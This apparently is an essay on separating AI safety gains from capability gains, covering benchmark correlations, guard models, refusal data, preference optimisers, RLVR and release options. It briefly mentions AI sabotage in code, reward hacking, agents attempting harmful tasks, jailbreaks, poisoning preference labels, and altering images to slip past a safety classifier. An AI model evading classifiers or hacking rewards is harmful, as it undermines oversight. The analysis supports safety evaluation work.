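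Two measures of the same property can give very different results. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues found that root mean square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score, another measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but this term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

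A team planning a release should therefore not rely on TruthfulQA, MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena as its evidence of a safety gain.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

Correlations like these can change a lot with the set of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools such as email. In one of them, R-Judge, a model sorts records of agents' actions into safe and unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly identified had an 85% correlation with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, that correlation was 16%, while the correlation between R-Judge's F1 score and MMLU was 76%.

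The researchers also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −64% with seven models but 2% with 18. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

AgentHarm also shows how a loss of ability can look like a gain in safety. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had the best score of the 18 models, perhaps partly because it lacked the ability to finish the tasks. A team whose training method damages a model could mistake the damage for safety, so it should count refusals and failed attempts separately.

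Ren and colleagues advise recalculating correlations as developers adopt new training methods. In their 2024 results, more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well. Wang and colleagues tested 41 models on a different set of jailbreaks, and the more capable models resisted slightly better, with a correlation of 34%.

Someone with results from dozens of models can use correlations to choose safety tests, but a team with four versions of its own model has too few. It should instead compare one model before and after the change. That comparison is also more relevant to the team, because a correlation across different companies' models doesn't measure the effect of any one method.

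### When a safety method also raises ability

A method can be valuable for safety even if it also makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues give several arguments for this. One is that people will need new ways to supervise AI systems that surpass them, for instance to find subtle sabotage in code, which would also help developers train more capable systems. Another is that a model may keep its abilities in a new situation but not its goals, so developers need to work on goals even if today's alignment scores are closely correlated with ability.

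Ren and colleagues don't trust such arguments as a guide to what a benchmark measures. They add that if the feared failures will persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. This is a stronger criticism of the benchmarks than of the methods. GPQA tracks ability because it is a hard science exam, but a researcher can still use it to study supervision by keeping the AI model the same and checking whether a new method helps non-experts reach more correct answers. The 77.7% correlation doesn't measure the effect of the method.

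They reply that researchers stop following rules such as "keep the model the same" once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the bias test BBQ includes some questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported the results on them as a measure of safety. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a team can still follow such rules when it tests its own release.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerability more than general scaling would predict. Because safety training adds protection that general progress doesn't, a gain in ability is a drawback to weigh against that protection rather than a reason to reject a method outright. The size of the drawback varies between the parts of a release.

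### A guard model

A guard model has almost no direct spillover, because it only labels text and leaves the assistant as capable as before. The indirect spillover could be larger, because a company with a free guard might launch a chatbot sooner, or launch one it would otherwise have considered too risky. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. They were more concerned that many companies had no credible safety work at all, but they advised watching for a false sense of security in future.

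A rough formula shows how much extra use would cancel out the benefit:

`harm with the guard / harm without it = G × (1 − c × r)`

G is how many times larger total use becomes because the guard exists, c is the share of harm that falls within the guard's categories, and r is the share of that harm it catches. If the guard covers every kind of harm and catches 80%, the ratio is 0.2 × G, so total harm increases only if use grows to more than five times its original level. If the guard covers half of the harm and catches 80% of that half, the ratio is 0.6 × G, and 67% growth in use would be enough to increase total harm.

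The formula assumes that new users behave like existing ones and that people give up when the guard blocks them. Determined attackers try again, so r is lower for them. The formula also leaves out the benefits of the extra products. Even so, it shows why it's useful to ask companies that use the guard whether they would have launched without it and which harms it doesn't cover.

Many open guards already exist, including the 18 that Wu and colleagues tested, so another guard for English chatbots would add little safety and little spillover. A guard that worked well in Arabic or in the African languages where current guards do badly would add much more safety. The maker should usually publish the weights and the training data, so that others can look for gaps in the data.

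### Refusal data

Of the four parts, examples of refusals have the best balance between improving safety and adding general ability. In the Tülu 3 experiment, they made the model much safer and changed its general ability by little more than chance variation. The team should also publish how often the trained model refuses harmless requests.

The main risk is that someone can swap the labels in a preference dataset and train a model to prefer the harmful answer. But anyone can already do this with HH-RLHF, and a list of harmful requests is much less dangerous than working answers to them. The team can therefore publish the requests and refusals in full and remove any answer that contains usable instructions for serious harm. If it removes the rejected half of a preference pair, it should replace it with a harmless but unhelpful description of the content, so other researchers know what is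 missing.

It also makes sense to keep some requests private as a test set, so that other developers can't train on them.

### A preference optimiser

A preference optimiser such as DPO trains a model towards whatever the labels favour, so it has no safety effect of its own. Preference training made Tülu 3 more capable but less safe, while it made Apertus 1.5 safer. The spillover from a new optimiser therefore comes mostly from making training easier for people who couldn't manage it before.

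Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, considered this risk for their own method. SuperHF replaces the reinforcement learning in RLHF with ordinary fine-tuning. The model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on that answer, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, then repeats the process with new prompts. Across many different settings, 37% of the RLHF runs broke down and only 15% increased the reward. None of the SuperHF runs broke down, and 85% increased the reward, although training took about six times as long.

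The team filled in an X-Risk Sheet for the paper. Asked about speeding up capabilities, they wrote that RLHF had perhaps stayed within large laboratories because it was so difficult. They said an easier method could "over-democratise" alignment techniques and attract more investment by making advanced chatbots more usable and more hyped. They also warned that people could use the method to train open models towards harmful preferences. They published their code anyway because open versions of RLHF were already spreading, which they believed made releasing a simpler and hopefully safer method increasingly worth the risk.

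That reasoning follows the third step of the procedure, and it was sound. The paper cites DPO, another simpler alternative to RLHF, already published by other researchers. A team publishing an optimiser today has even less reason to expect it to give anyone a new ability.

The sheet is less reliable on the size of the effects. It reports a significant improvement on safety benchmarks, but the main text reports no significant difference in average safety scores between almost all the models tested. The sheet also reports no significant change in capabilities, based on tests of knowledge and common sense. Those tests don't measure how pleasant a chatbot is to use, which was the spillover the authors feared. In a separate comparison of eight models, GPT-4 preferred a SuperHF model's answers overall. A team that fills in its own sheet should measure the spillover it is worried about and have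 someone else check its answers.

The maker of an optimiser can also influence how others use it. Many users will start with the example data that comes with the code, so that data should include pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer.

### RLVR, the hardest case

RLVR was released as part of an alignment recipe, but it is hard to defend as a safety method. In the smallest Tülu 3 model, it slightly raised general ability and lowered safety. The X-Risk Sheet lists both reasoning and following clear instructions as general capabilities.

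Tests on small models would also have underestimated the spillover. RLVR improved competition mathematics scores more than four times as much for the largest Tülu 3 model as for the smallest. Ai2's *tulu 3 405B* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had found a similar pattern with its R1 reasoning model. A team that can run only small experiments should allow for this when estimating a method's effect on the largest models.

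RLVR has since become a standard way to improve reasoning, so it matters how much Tülu 3 contributed to its spread. The name came from Tülu 3. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls that his team nearly called the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards" but chose "verifiable" because a program can check code or instructions even when there are many right answers.

The idea of training language models using known correct answers predates Tülu 3. Projects called STaR and TRICE did this in 2022 and 2023. VinePPO, which also came before the first big reasoning models, rewarded right answers on GSM8K and MATH, the two collections of mathematics problems that Tülu 3 used. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's most important addition was keeping the model good at everything else while it trained on problems like these.

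OpenAI can't have got the method from Tülu 3, because it announced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, two months before Ai2 published. DeepSeek could have read the paper before it released R1 on 20 January 2025, but two months is very little time to develop and train such a model from someone else's recipe. The training also differed, because DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment applied GRPO directly to a base model, whereas Ai2 used PPO after SFT and DPO. DeepSeek therefore very likely developed its method independently of Tülu 3, though not of o1. *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, calls R1 a surprisingly fast replication of o1.

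Lambert writes that o1 and R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and that the whole industry made it a priority soon afterwards. He was the first author of the Tülu 3 paper, so he had reason to claim more of the credit, which makes his account more believable. His list of notable 2025 reports on reasoning models begins with R1, and he describes Alibaba's Qwen 3 as using a similar recipe. Of the 26 models and datasets on the list, 24 have open weights, but only ten have open or mostly open data.

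The clearest uses of Tülu 3 are smaller in scale. Other teams trained on its data, and Ai2 built on its recipe. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes Olmo 3 as a reasoning update to that recipe. The working code and worked example probably also saved universities and small companies time. But if any single publication sped up reasoning models across the industry, R1 is a much better candidate, because it showed the method working at full scale and came with publicly downloadable weights.

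*Lecture 5* reports that this kind of training seems to have become practical only with models from about 2024 onwards, because earlier ones weren't good enough to learn from it. That may be why publishing the basic idea earlier had so little effect. A method's spillover can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly as models improve, even if the method doesn't change. A team assessing an old idea should ask whether current models can use it.

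When Ai2 published RLVR in November 2024, the main ideas were already public and OpenAI had a successful reasoning model. Ai2 could not have known that R1 was coming, but it could reasonably expect others to follow OpenAI within a year or so. Publishing was therefore defensible, mainly because it let outsiders study problems such as reward hacking. It would have been much harder to defend if Ai2 had been the first to make the method work on a leading model.

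### Choosing how much to release

| Option | What the maker still controls | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | Nobody can undo it | Refusal data, and methods with public equivalents |
| Weights only | The training data and method | Outsiders get the model's abilities but can't check how it was made | Guards whose training data is private or dangerous |
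| Approved applicants | Who uses the tool, and for how long | Small or unknown groups may not qualify, and few outsiders can test it | Tools that would help attackers and have few legitimate users |
| Delay | The date | It achieves nothing once others publish | New methods with a real lead, or releases with a fault to fix |

Releasing only the weights of a capable assistant can spread its abilities while hindering safety research. Anyone who downloads the model gets all its abilities, and can pass many of them on by training another model on its answers. OpenThoughts, one of the datasets on Lambert's list, contains 1.2 million examples collected this way from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Keeping the training data private does little to limit this, but it prevents the kind of work Goodfire did with Olmo, tracing a safety problem to its source. Releasing only the weights makes more sense for a guard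 model, because its abilities are narrow and its training data may contain real users' messages.

Limiting access to approved applicants works best for a tool that runs on the maker's servers. OpenAI does this with its child-safety classifier. Someone who had the classifier's weights could privately alter an abusive image until the classifier missed it. Because the classifier runs on OpenAI's servers, the company can notice repeated attempts and end that person's access. Limiting access doesn't work for a method, because the maker can't take back an explanation once applicants have read it.

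Delaying a release helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent. If Ai2 had held RLVR back for six months from November 2024, the release of R1 in January 2025 would have made the remaining four months pointless. Keeping a method secret also helps less if the maker announces the results. In September 2024, OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score in a mathematics competition rose as the company used more computing power for training. Lambert reproduces the chart in his Cornell talk. Competitors could see that the approach was worth pursuing, and R1 came out four months later.

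A team that delays a release should set a date, state what it expects to gain by then, and name anything that would end the delay early, such as a competitor's publication. It can still publish refusal data and a guard model straight away, because other developers can use them without the new training method.
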